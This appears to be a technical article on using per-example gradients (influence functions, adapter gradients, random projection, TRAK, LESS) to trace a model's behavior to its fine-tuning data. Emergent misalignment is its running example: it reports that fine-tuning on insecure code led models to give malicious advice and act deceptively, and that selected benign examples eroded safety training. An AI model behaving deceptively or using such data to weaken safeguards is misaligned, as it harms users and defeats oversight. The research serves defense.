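# Affordable per-example gradients for tracing a model's behavior to its fine-tuning data

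## What per-example gradients tell us and why they cost too much

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. Researchers apply it both to the large text collections that language models first learn from and to fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of prompts and responses. One family of methods compares gradients, the derivatives used to compute updates during training. These methods are difficult to use on models with billions of parameters because the gradient of a single example takes up as much space as the model itself.

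### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with insecure code that the requests had not asked for. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when answering questions unrelated to programming. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the models that showed it most strongly. Control experiments link the effect to the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code with a benign educational framing, did not develop it.

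Suppose a developer mixes a few thousand such examples into a much larger fine-tuning set, and the model then starts giving dangerous advice to people who say they are bored. The developer wants to know which examples caused this.

Reading the fine-tuning examples may not show which ones caused a behavior. Insecure code looks like ordinary code, and a filter for toxic or violent content finds none in it. Flawless data can also do damage. He and colleagues (2024), whose work Reddy and colleagues build on, used gradients to pick 100 harmless examples and fine-tuned a model on them. Attacks on the model's safety training then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the chosen examples were lists, bullet points and math questions. In the bad-advice datasets that Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) study in *The Unequal Influence of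 Bad Advice*, every example is harmful, so a harmfulness label cannot identify the ones that mattered most.

### From one training step to a score

A language model's loss on an example z is low when the model gives the example's response a high probability. The per-example gradient g(z) is the derivative of that loss with respect to the model's parameters, with one entry per parameter. In its simplest form, training on z subtracts a small multiple of g(z) from the parameters, so the gradient shows how that example would change the model.

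We also need a gradient for the behavior. The simplest way to get this query gradient, q, is to collect the model's harmful answers, compute the loss on them, and differentiate. Reddy and colleagues do roughly this, keeping only answers that a judge model found clearly misaligned and averaging an example's similarity to each of them. Paulo and colleagues sample ten answers to each of 44 questions, have a judge score them, and center the scores within each question, so that aligned and misaligned answers enter with opposite signs. Harmful answers share a great deal with harmless ones, so without centering, part of the query gradient would represent writing in English or giving advice at all.

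With both gradients in hand, a first-order expansion gives the effect of one training step of size η:

change in query loss ≈ −η (q · g(z))

If the dot product q · g(z) is positive, a step on z lowers the loss on the harmful answers, making them more likely. The dot product can therefore serve as an influence score, the number an attribution method gives an example for a given behavior. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) starts from this derivation and adds up the dot products over several checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), weighting each by the learning rate at that checkpoint.

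The derivation holds for small steps of plain gradient descent, taken on one example at a time. It leaves out how training on the rest of the data changes the model afterwards. Fine-tuning normally uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's update using a running record of past gradients, so Xia and colleagues replace the raw training gradient with the Adam update.

Gradient length causes a separate problem. When the loss is an average over the tokens of a response, long responses tend to have short gradients, and Xia and colleagues found that the dot product then heavily favors short examples. Their remedy is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

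cos(q, g(z)) = (q · g(z)) / (‖q‖ ‖g(z)‖)

Cosine scoring compares gradients by direction and ignores their length, which is partly noise but also carries some information. An example that the model already fits well has a tiny gradient and would barely change the parameters, yet it can still rank first by cosine similarity.

### What curvature adds

The dot product describes one step. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to deep learning, address the finished model: how would it differ if training had given z slightly more weight? In the form that most current methods use, the score is

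score(z) = qᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

Here H is the curvature matrix, either the Hessian of the training loss (its matrix of second derivatives) or a substitute for it. The damping λ is a constant added to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists and stays stable. Koh and Liang's version has a minus sign in front because they track the change in the loss itself.

The inverse Hessian shrinks gradient components along directions in which the training loss curves steeply, since moving far in those directions would raise the loss on the rest of the data. Components along flat directions stay large. Take a model with two parameters, a damped curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and a query gradient of (1, 1). Example A has gradient (3, 1) and example B has (0, 2). A scores higher by dot product, 4 to 2, and by cosine, 0.89 to 0.71. With curvature included, B scores higher, 2 to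 1.03. Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7, although many of them hurt.

Curvature can change the ranking of examples as well as the scale of their scores. This weakens a common justification for leaving it out. Reddy and colleagues, for example, drop it because they only need to rank examples and so don't need calibrated scores. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, varied how many curvature directions they kept for a small GPT-2 model, starting from none, which is the plain dot product. Attribution quality approached that of the full matrix well before they had kept them all. The better argument for dropping curvature is that Paulo and colleagues found cosine scoring only slightly worse than a good curvature approximation on bad-advice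 data.

Koh and Liang derive the influence formula for a strictly convex loss and for parameters exactly at the minimum. Fine-tuned language models meet neither condition. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out that such models have many equally good optima and usually stop training before reaching one, so the true Hessian may have no inverse or may have negative eigenvalues. They substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. The score then estimates a more local effect, that of fitting z a little better while a penalty holds the model close to its present outputs and parameters. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss large reorganizations inside a model. It is not known whether emergent misalignment involves such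 a reorganization, which is a reason for some caution.

The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix. A single weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 17 million parameters, so its block of the curvature matrix has some 280 trillion entries. The usual solution is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats layers as independent and approximates each layer's block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, the covariance of the layer's inputs and the covariance of the gradients at its outputs. It then computes the eigenvectors of that product and re-estimates the curvature along each one. For the layer above, this requires storing about 50 million numbers. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

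### How good the scores are

Judging any of these scores requires comparing it with what happens when the training data actually changes. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced. An evaluator draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a new model on each. For each subset, the evaluator adds up the influence scores of its examples to predict the behavior of the model trained on it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and measured values, averaged over queries. It assumes that the effects of examples add up, and it requires roughly 100 to 500 retrained models.

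Even expensive methods can score modestly by this measure. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and scored 50 queries. EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses gradients before comparing them, reached 0.18. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.98. In this test, moving from the full run to a single checkpoint lost far more accuracy than moving from EK-FAC to compressed gradients. GPT-2 is small, and TrackStar differs from EK-FAC in more than compression, so the relative losses may differ in other settings. Still, a compressed gradient should be judged against what a full gradient at one checkpoint can achieve, which is well short of a perfect score.

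### The storage bill

Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, is a realistic example. The version that Reddy and colleagues processed has 939,343 examples. At two bytes per value, a full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, so the gradients for all the examples take about 13 petabytes.

Two reductions bring this down. The first is to compute gradients for fewer parameters, most commonly with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and only B and A are trained. The rank is the inner dimension of that product; at rank one, B is a single column and A a single row. In a model shaped like Llama 2 7B, rank-32 adapters on all the linear layers of its 32 blocks have about 80 million parameters, a little over 1% of the total.

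The second reduction is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector. Inner products between these vectors roughly match those between the original gradients. Xia and colleagues keep 8,192 values per example. The result is a gradient feature, a version of the per-example gradient small enough to store and compare.

The table's last column uses a cloud storage price of about $0.03 per terabyte per hour, which Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) quote in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

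| What one keeps per example | Values | Size per example | All of Tulu 3 | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, 7B model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 13 PB | about $290,000 |
| Rank-32 adapter gradient | 80 million | 160 MB | 150 TB | about $3,300 |
| Projected gradient feature | 8,192 | 16 KB | 15 GB | about $0.34 |

These totals are for one checkpoint, and each further checkpoint adds the same amount. The bottom row is consistent with the 17.7 GB that Xia and colleagues report for about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints, which works out to 8,192 two-byte values per example at each checkpoint.

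Even if the storage in the top row were affordable, it wouldn't save time, because Grosse and colleagues observe that reading a large model's full gradients from disk takes longer than recomputing them. Without a compact store, every new batch of queries requires another pass over the data. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score 256 queries against a billion training tokens, mainly because it has to recompute the training gradients each time.

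### Why compute shrinks less

Storage falls by a factor of about 850,000 from the top row of the table to the bottom, but compute falls much less. Every example still has to go forward through the whole model, and the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. By the usual estimate, the forward pass, the backward flow of the error signal and the calculation of weight gradients each take about the same amount of compute. Adapters avoid only the last of these, so they save at most a third of the work. Random projection saves none of it and adds a multiplication.

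Choe and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for a whole training set takes about as much compute as one epoch of training. Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on a single A100 GPU to compute the gradient features, but less than a minute to compare them with the queries. At the same rate, computing features for Tulu 3 at one checkpoint would take around 42 GPU-hours, which is practical to do once but tedious to repeat for every new question. Reddy and colleagues processed the dataset in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, but they used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and stopped the backward pass after the top four blocks.

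The developer with the misbehaving model therefore has several choices to make before computing anything. One is which parameters to differentiate. Emergent misalignment makes it look risky to use only some of them, because a single rank-one adapter is enough to produce it, so the relevant part of the gradient may be very small and easy to leave out. Another is how many dimensions to keep after projection, since the features have to preserve that part among thousands of unrelated directions. The developer must also decide what to store, because features saved for one query may have to serve others that nobody has thought of yet. Finally, the developer needs a way to check the scores before using them to delete data, when retraining a few hundred 7-billion-parameter models is impractical.

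## Choosing which parameters to differentiate

How much one loses by differentiating only a low-rank adapter depends on where the adapter came from, because its two matrices determine which parts of the full gradient are kept. The adapter may come from the training run under study, a short separate run, or a decomposition of fully trained weights.

### The gradient of an adapter

Take one linear layer with weight matrix W and an adapter BA of rank r. Its output for an input x is

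y = (W + sBA)x

where s is a fixed scale, usually a setting called alpha divided by r. Let x_t be the layer's input at token t, and δ_t the derivative of the loss with respect to its output there. The gradient for the full weight matrix adds up one outer product per token:

G = Σ_t δ_t x_tᵀ

The chain rule gives the gradients for the two adapter matrices:

gradient for B = s Σ_t δ_t (A x_t)ᵀ = s G Aᵀ

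gradient for A = s Σ_t (Bᵀ δ_t) x_tᵀ = s Bᵀ G

Each adapter matrix's gradient is the full gradient G multiplied by the transpose of the other adapter matrix. The product GAᵀ keeps the part of each input that lies in the row space of A, and BᵀG keeps the part of each output gradient that lies in the column space of B. The part of G outside both spaces is lost.

For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, with s = 1, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ, GAᵀ is the first column of G and BᵀG is its second row. The top right entry of G appears in neither, so a training example whose full gradient is nonzero only in that entry would score zero on every query, however well its full gradient matched the query's.

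In exchange, the gradient becomes much smaller. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, G has 16.8 million entries, while the gradient of a rank-32 adapter has 262,144, a sixty-fourth as many. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) put rank-8 adapters on all the linear layers of Llama 3.1 8B and got 21 million gradient entries per example. They collect these gradients during the ordinary backward pass of fine-tuning and use them to pick the better half of each batch, which adds 5.4% to the time per step.

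The dot product of two examples' adapter gradients shows what the scores measure. With ⟨X, Y⟩ for the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices, it is

s² (⟨G₁, G₂AᵀA⟩ + ⟨G₁, BBᵀG₂⟩)

The full-gradient score would be ⟨G₁, G₂⟩. The adapter version gives more weight to directions in which A and B are large. It also depends on how the product BA is split into factors. Doubling B and halving A leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it doubles the gradient for A and halves the gradient for B, which can change dot products and cosines. An inverse curvature matrix would cancel this rescaling, apart from the effect of damping.

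### The trap at initialization

Adapters normally start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and training begins from the unmodified model. At that point the gradient for A, sBᵀG, is exactly zero for every example. If a developer attaches a new adapter and differentiates before training it, half of each square layer's features will be zeros. Code that scales each matrix's gradient to unit length will then divide by zero, but code that scales the whole vector will run without an error because the gradient for B is still nonzero. Checking the gradients for A and B separately would reveal the problem.

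The remaining half of the gradient is usable because, with a random A, GAᵀ is a random compression of the layer's inputs, which roughly preserves inner products. Methods that project gradients during the backward pass deliberately use the same effect. The main concern is then which model to attach the adapter to, since gradients from a model that has not yet learned a behavior may be of little use for tracing its cause.

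### Models fine-tuned with an adapter

If the developer fine-tuned the model with an adapter and still has A and B, the adapter gradient covers everything that training could have changed. W stayed frozen, so the parts of G that the adapter gradient omits describe steps that no example could have caused. One such case is a model that a rank-one adapter has made broadly misaligned. The scores still have the general weaknesses of first-order estimates at one checkpoint. The developer also has to differentiate the query with respect to A and B at that same checkpoint.

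Sometimes the developer has merged the adapter into W and deleted the factors. Subtracting the original weights from the merged ones recovers sBA, up to rounding error, and a singular value decomposition splits it into two factors. These span the same subspaces as the original factors, but usually with different bases. Scores computed without a curvature correction may therefore differ from those computed from the original factors.

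### LESS and the stand-in adapter

Other models have no adapter to differentiate, because the developer trained all the weights or has not trained the model yet. Xia and colleagues dealt with the second situation in 2024. They wanted to choose the 5% of an instruction dataset that would most improve a model at a given task, before training on it. Their method, LESS, trains an adapter briefly and uses it as a stand-in for the later run:

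1. Train a rank-128 adapter on the attention matrices of Llama 2 7B, using a random 5% of the data for four epochs. Save a checkpoint after each epoch, along with the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. This adapter has 135 million parameters, 1.95% of the model's total.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the adapter gradient of every example in the full dataset and convert it into the update that Adam would make.
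3. Shorten each update to 8,192 values by random projection and save it.
4. Compute plain gradients for a few examples of the target task, project them with the same random matrix, and average them within each subtask.
5. Score each training example by cosine similarity, summed over the checkpoints with learning-rate weights, and keep its highest score on any subtask.

The developer then trains the real model on the top 5%.

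The conversion in step 2 can make examples look more alike under cosine similarity than their gradients are. Adam divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. When one inserts a single example's gradient into these averages, the momentum left over from earlier steps adds nearly the same vector to every example's update. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using only the running average of squares, which rescales each parameter's gradient without adding anything to it.

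Step 2 takes nearly all the compute, processing about six gradients per second over 48 hours of GPU time. The warmup run in step 1 processes only a twentieth as many examples, counting repeats. These figures are from 2024, so a developer should measure the rate on current hardware before relying on them.

Xia and colleagues also varied the warmup. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks after they trained Llama 2 7B on the selected 5%. Training on the whole dataset gives 49.6.

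| Source of the features | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 46.0 |
| Llama 2 7B without warmup | 46.2 |
| Warmup on 5% of the data, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Warmup on 5%, four checkpoints | 49.3 |
| Warmup on 25% | 49.9 |
| Warmup on 100% | 50.5 |

Gradients from the model without warmup were hardly better than random choice. These were plain gradients, since an untrained adapter has no Adam averages, but that explains little of the gap, because plain gradients still reached 49.7 after warmup on all the data.

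The experiments measure whether the chosen data helps with a task, which is an easier test than finding the cause of a behavior. The selected 5% contains about 13,500 examples, and many of them could be poor choices without spoiling the result. A developer who wants to delete the examples behind a model's bad advice needs the individual scores to be right much more often.

A random warmup sample may also contain too little of the harmful data. Suppose 6,000 insecure-code examples, the number in the original dataset, are mixed into a fine-tuning set the size of Tulu 3. A 5% sample would include about 300 of them among 47,000 examples. Nobody has shown whether that mixture would make the warmup model misaligned. If it didn't, the stand-in adapter might have no direction that corresponds to the behavior, and its gradients would be of little use for tracing the behavior.

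Reddy and colleagues measured how well gradient similarity to harmful answers separates insecure code from matched secure code. They report the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and 0.431 for the same model before that fine-tuning. A stand-in model should therefore show the behavior before anyone trusts its gradients. Taking gradients from the misbehaving model itself is safer if it is available.

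Using a different model as the stand-in adds more uncertainty. Xia and colleagues found that data chosen with Llama 2 7B worked well for Mistral 7B, but data chosen with three small Pythia models mostly failed to beat random selection for Llama 2 7B. The scores on a multilingual question-answering test were 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, against 52.7 for random data. They ran the Pythia comparison only once per setting, so the small differences mean little, but data chosen with the 14-million-parameter model did clearly worse than random data.

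### Curvature for small adapters

Small adapters also reduce the computation needed to include curvature in the score. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) approximates the inverse curvature matrix using only dot products between gradients.

They start from a common substitute for the curvature of a layer, the average of the outer products g_i g_iᵀ over all n training examples. Inverting this average directly is too expensive for a large layer. DataInf reverses the order of the two operations. It inverts each example's matrix separately and averages the inverses:

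((1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ_i (g_i g_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix for one example is an outer product plus a multiple of the identity, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse directly. With a positive score for helpful examples, the contribution of one layer becomes

(1/λ) [ q · g(z) − (1/n) Σ_i (q · g_i)(g_i · g(z)) / (λ + ‖g_i‖²) ]

The first term is the ordinary dot product. The second subtracts the part of the match that z and the query share with the training data in general. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas for exact inversion it grows with the cube of that number.

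Averaging the inverses instead of inverting the average introduces an error. With a single parameter, two training gradients of 1 and 3, and a damping of 1, the exact inverse is 1/6, or about 0.17, while the average of the separate inverses, 1/2 and 1/10, is 0.30. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error in a layer's inverse grows at most with the square of its parameter count. A rank-4 adapter on a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has 32,768 parameters, 512 times fewer than the layer, so the bound shrinks by a factor of about 260,000. Kwon and colleagues note that the bound may be pessimistic, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a small error.

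Kwon and colleagues measured the error by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, an older text classifier, with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4 and computing the exact influence for comparison. On a paraphrase-detection task at rank 1, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for the plain dot product. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Computing 4,500 scores on another task took 13 seconds with DataInf and over three hours with the exact method.

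Their results on Llama 2 13B look much more decisive. Using ten types of math word problems, they measured what share of the 90 highest-ranked training examples were of the same type as the test problem. The share was 99.9% for DataInf and 25.8% for the dot product. However, the test assumes that training examples of the same type are influential, and nobody retrained the model to check this.

DataInf's formula suggests why it did so well there. It shrinks a gradient direction in proportion to the average squared cosine between that direction and the training gradients. An exact inverse can shrink a direction a hundredfold, but DataInf can do so only if nearly every training gradient points along that direction. Fine-tuning data with a rigid shared format may come close to this, in which case DataInf removes the component the gradients share. In a mixed dataset like Tulu 3, where gradients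 point in many directions, the correction should be weak and the scores close to plain dot products.

### Converting a full fine-tune

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained all the weights of Llama 7B and three Pythia models on human preference data, then tried to find which examples had made the models more biased or less truthful. Because of DataInf's error bound, they converted the fine-tuned models into adapter form. For each linear layer, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, applied a singular value decomposition to the difference, and kept the four largest components as a rank-4 adapter.

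The decomposition writes the difference as a sum of rank-one matrices, each with a size called its singular value. Keeping the r largest gives the closest possible matrix of rank r, measured by squared error. For example, if the singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, their squares add up to 85 and the two largest account for 80, so a rank-2 adapter retains 94% of the change by this measure. But if the third component makes the model misaligned, the conversion removes that behavior despite the high retained share. A small amount of harmful data in a large mixture could well produce a small component.

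Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju checked their scores by looking at examples that seemed likely to be harmful, and most of the scores matched their expectations, but they did not measure what their conversion lost. A better check is to run the behavioral test on the converted model. If the model no longer gives dangerous advice, its gradients are unsuitable for tracing that behavior.

Instead of adding the adapter BA to the original weights, one can freeze the fine-tuned weights minus BA and add BA to those. The sum is exactly the fine-tuned weights, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But the gradients still cover only the adapter's directions, while full fine-tuning could move the weights in any direction. Conversion therefore loses more than differentiating an adapter that was trained during fine-tuning, even at the same rank.

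### Choosing layers and components

Leaving out whole layers also saves work. The backward pass starts at the output and can stop at the earliest layer whose gradient is needed, so using only the last layers takes the least computation. Using only the first layers saves storage but hardly any backward computation.

Reddy and colleagues tested how many of the last transformer blocks they needed to differentiate. On a math benchmark, they scored each test problem by its cosine similarity to the nearest training example, then measured how well this score predicted which problems the model had newly learned to solve. The AUC was 0.65 with the last two blocks and 0.684 with the last four, and six or eight blocks improved it only slightly more. They chose four and report a 91.53% speedup over their method without the restriction.

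If that figure means 91.53% less running time, skipping most of the backward pass cannot account for all of it, since removing the entire pass would save only about two-thirds. They also no longer had to keep activations for the other blocks, so they could fit larger batches into memory, which may explain the rest. They chose the number of blocks using math problems, which is a more important limitation, because predicting which math problems a model learns to solve may depend on different layers than tracing bad advice to insecure code.

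Other studies disagree about which layers matter. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju dropped the first half of the layers in their two largest models with little change in the results, but they were mainly interested in averages over a whole dataset, which can hide changes in the ranking of single examples. Yeh and colleagues (2022) instead recommended using the word embeddings. They argued that gradients from different examples largely cancel out in late layers, so the weights there barely move even though individual gradients are large. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) tested this argument by retraining models on data filtered with different layers. The amount of cancellation had little or no correlation with the accuracy of the retrained models, so it is a poor guide to choosing layers.

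Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared individual weight matrices in a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model. They had another model paraphrase 988 of its fine-tuning examples, then tested whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to the gradient of its original than to those of other examples with similar wording. Using the full gradient, they matched the paraphrase to its original in 99.3% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing among the five candidates.

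In a harder version, where the OLMo model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, the full gradient succeeded only 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Used individually, the gate matrices in the feed-forward layers averaged 25.6%, and the value matrices in the attention layers averaged 19.8%. Early and late layers did better on average than middle ones. A greedy search that repeatedly added the matrix that raised accuracy most found a small set that reached about 36%.

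The harder version resembles the misalignment problem because in both, the query gradient comes from answers that the model wrote. It shows that full gradients can fail on such queries, and a projection that accurately preserves the full gradient will fail in the same way. However, the developer has the advantage of being able to average over many harmful answers, while each query in this test was a single answer.

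The 36% is probably too optimistic. The search chose matrices by their accuracy on the same examples that Hinterleitner and colleagues used to report the result, so some of the gain may be luck. Their compute comparison also needs care because it depends on the size of the projections. Selection took about 4 GPU-hours and the random projections over 900, but they projected each gradient to between 1% and 5% of its original length. For this model, 1% is 12 million values, about 1,500 times as many as LESS keeps.

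One can give each group of parameters a weight instead of keeping some parameters and dropping others. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) first measured how much the groups differ by fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion with adapters, dividing the adapter parameters into 128 groups, and computing the LDS with each group alone. Some groups predicted the results of retraining well, while others contributed almost nothing. Within the attention layers, the output matrices did better than the query, key and value matrices.

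They then learned one weight per group without any labels. The procedure takes the training examples that currently score highest for a query and adjusts the weights to raise their scores relative to the overall size of the scores. It repeats this with the new top examples and usually finishes within a minute. For a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, the weights raised the LDS of the plain dot product from 0.063 to 0.092 and that of EK-FAC from 0.151 to 0.183. The gain for EK-FAC suggests that a curvature correction does not fully account for differences between layers.

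Because the procedure treats the current top examples as correct, it can also reinforce a mistake. If the unweighted scores rank ordinary coding examples above the insecure ones, the learned weights may widen that gap.

The best weights also depended on the question. On images with known sources, weights learned for the subject of a picture raised the share of correct subject matches among the top ten examples from 19.4% to 50.6%, but lowered the share of correct style matches from 61.8% to 30.6%. If language models are similar, layers that work for math could be a poor choice for misalignment. This is a reason to keep the features of different layers separate, so that they can be reweighted for each new question.

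A developer can choose the parameters for a particular behavior by running a pilot study that takes little compute. Hinterleitner and colleagues point out that the dot product over all parameters is the sum of the dot products over the individual weight matrices. With one query gradient in memory, the developer can compute the full gradient of a training example, save one dot product and one squared length per matrix, and discard the gradient. A model shaped like Llama 2 7B has 224 such matrices in its blocks, so the developer saves 448 numbers per example. The developer can then use these numbers to compute the cosine score for any combination of matrices without another backward pass.

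The pilot needs a few thousand examples, including some known to cause the behavior and harmless ones that closely resemble them. The developer should choose the matrices using one half of the examples and test them on the other, to avoid the problem with the greedy search. If the last four blocks separate the two groups in the second half about as well as all the blocks do, the developer can reasonably use the backward pass that takes less compute for that behavior.

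## Random projection and how many dimensions to keep

Once the developer has chosen which parameters to differentiate, random projection can shorten each gradient to a few thousand values. The number to keep depends on how the developer will compare the gradients. For cosine scores, it has to be large enough that the projection's random error is smaller than the similarities of interest. For scores that include curvature, it also depends on the damping.

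### Why a random matrix preserves inner products

Take a matrix P with m rows and one column per parameter, and fill it with independent normal random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/m. The gradient feature of an example is Pg, a vector of m values, and the query becomes Pq. Their inner product is an average over the rows:

(Pq) · (Pg) = (1/m) Σ_i (r_i · q)(r_i · g)

Here r_i is row i of P, rescaled so that its entries have variance 1. Multiplying out one term of the sum gives the product of every entry of q with every entry of g, each multiplied by two random numbers. When the entries come from different positions, the random numbers are independent and their product averages to zero. When the positions are the same, the product is a square that averages to one. Each term therefore equals q · g on average, and taking the mean over m rows reduces the scatter. For unit vectors with cosine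 c, the result is

standard deviation of the error = √((1 + c²)/m) ≈ 1/√m

The number of values to keep does not depend on the number of parameters, so a gradient with 7 billion entries needs no more values than one with 80 million. Halving the error takes four times as many values.

Suppose a developer wants to find examples whose cosine with the query is 0.02. The table shows how well three projection dimensions would work for this. The last column assumes that all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 have a true cosine of exactly zero, so any score above 0.02 is due to projection error.

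| Values kept | Standard deviation of the error | 0.02 in standard deviations | Unrelated examples scoring above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.3 | about 350,000 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 1.8 | about 33,000 |
| 57,344 | 0.004 | 4.8 | about 1 |

With 256 values, a cosine of 0.02 is undetectable. With 8,192, the number that LESS keeps, the scores would help someone looking for suspicious groups of examples but would be a poor basis for deleting individual ones. If the dataset also contained 6,000 insecure-code examples with a true cosine of 0.02, about 3,000 of them would score above that level, alongside the 33,000 unrelated ones. Insecure-code examples would then be 13 times as common among those high scorers as in the whole dataset. With 57,344 values, nearly every example above 0.02 would be a real match.

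Averaging the gradients of many harmful answers into one query can reduce the number of values needed. Suppose the gradient of one harmful answer has length 1, with a part of length 0.2 that all harmful answers share and a remainder that varies at random between answers. Averaging 100 answers leaves the shared part at 0.2 and shrinks the remainder from 0.98 to about 0.1. The cosine between the query and a training example that matches only the shared part then rises from 0.02 to 0.09, which is about eight standard deviations of the projection error even with 8,192 values.

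### Projecting each module separately

Paulo and colleagues project the gradient of each module separately to 256 values, so a model with 224 modules would have 57,344 values per example. If all modules contribute equally to the length of both gradients being compared, their independent errors partly cancel, and the total error is the same as for a single projection to 57,344 values.

The error is larger when a few modules dominate. With a_l and b_l for the lengths of module l's parts of the two unit gradients, it is

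standard deviation of the error ≈ √(Σ_l a_l² b_l² / 256)

If one module holds half of the squared length of both gradients, the error is 0.031, more than seven times the error for equal modules. If one module holds all of it, the error returns to 0.063. A developer who suspects that a behavior depends on a small part of the model should check how the squared length of the query gradient divides among modules, and keep more values for the modules with the largest shares. Hinterleitner and colleagues make the number of values proportional to each module's parameter count, but a module with many parameters doesn't necessarily have a long gradient.

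### Errors that similar examples share

The table treats the errors of different examples as independent, but the developer projects every gradient with the same matrix P. The error for an example is the dot product of its gradient with the fixed vector PᵀPq − q. Examples with similar gradients therefore have similar errors, and a group of insecure-code examples can move up or down the ranking together. Averaging the scores within the group does not remove this shared error.

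The developer can estimate the projection error from the stored features alone. For a Gaussian projection, the first and second halves of the values are two independent projections of the same gradient, each with an error √2 times that of the full projection. The developer can compute the score of each example, or the average score of each group, from each half separately. If the two halves produce different rankings, the features have too few dimensions for the question. When the developer has projected each module separately, each half should contain half of every module's values.

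Several kinds of random matrix give about the same error as a Gaussian one. The entries can be plus or minus 1/√m, or the matrix can be sparse, with a fixed number of nonzero entries per column, which requires fewer multiplications. The library *dattri-LLM* (2026) offers both, along with a mask that keeps a fixed random subset of the gradient's entries. A mask requires almost no computation, but it works badly if a few entries account for most of the match between an example and the query, since it will probably miss them.

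### How TRAK works

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, combines random projection with a curvature correction. It builds on logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of removing one training example. TRAK approximates the trained network by a logistic regression and applies that formula:

1. Choose an output of the model and treat it as linear in the parameters. For a classifier, the output is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Near the trained parameters θ*, the approximation is f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*) · (θ − θ*). The training loss equals log(1 + e^(−f)), so the linear model is a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of f.
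2. Project each gradient to get a feature φ(z) = P∇f(z; θ*).
3. Stack the training features as the rows of a matrix Φ and compute score(z) = φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) (1 − p_z), where p_z is the model's probability for the correct answer to z.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Shrink all scores toward zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest to exactly zero. This improved the results only for tasks with more than two classes.

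Park and colleagues chose f to suit the first step. The loss itself would be a worse choice because it is much further from linear in the parameters. The exact formula for logistic regression also has a denominator and a weight for each example, but they dropped both after finding that these made little difference.

A language model solves one classification problem per token. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, average the output function over the tokens of a text and leave the rest of the method almost unchanged, except that they drop the factor 1 − p_z. When a model is very confident, p_z can be so close to 1 that this factor rounds to zero, which makes the example's score zero for every query. Fine-tuned models often fit their training data closely, so a developer who keeps the factor should check for scores that are exactly zero.

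The third step is closely related to the influence function. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that (1 − p)∇f is the negative gradient of the loss and that ΦᵀΦ serves as the curvature matrix. TRAK is therefore roughly an influence function with projected gradients and, in its original form, no damping.

### Generating the projection without storing it

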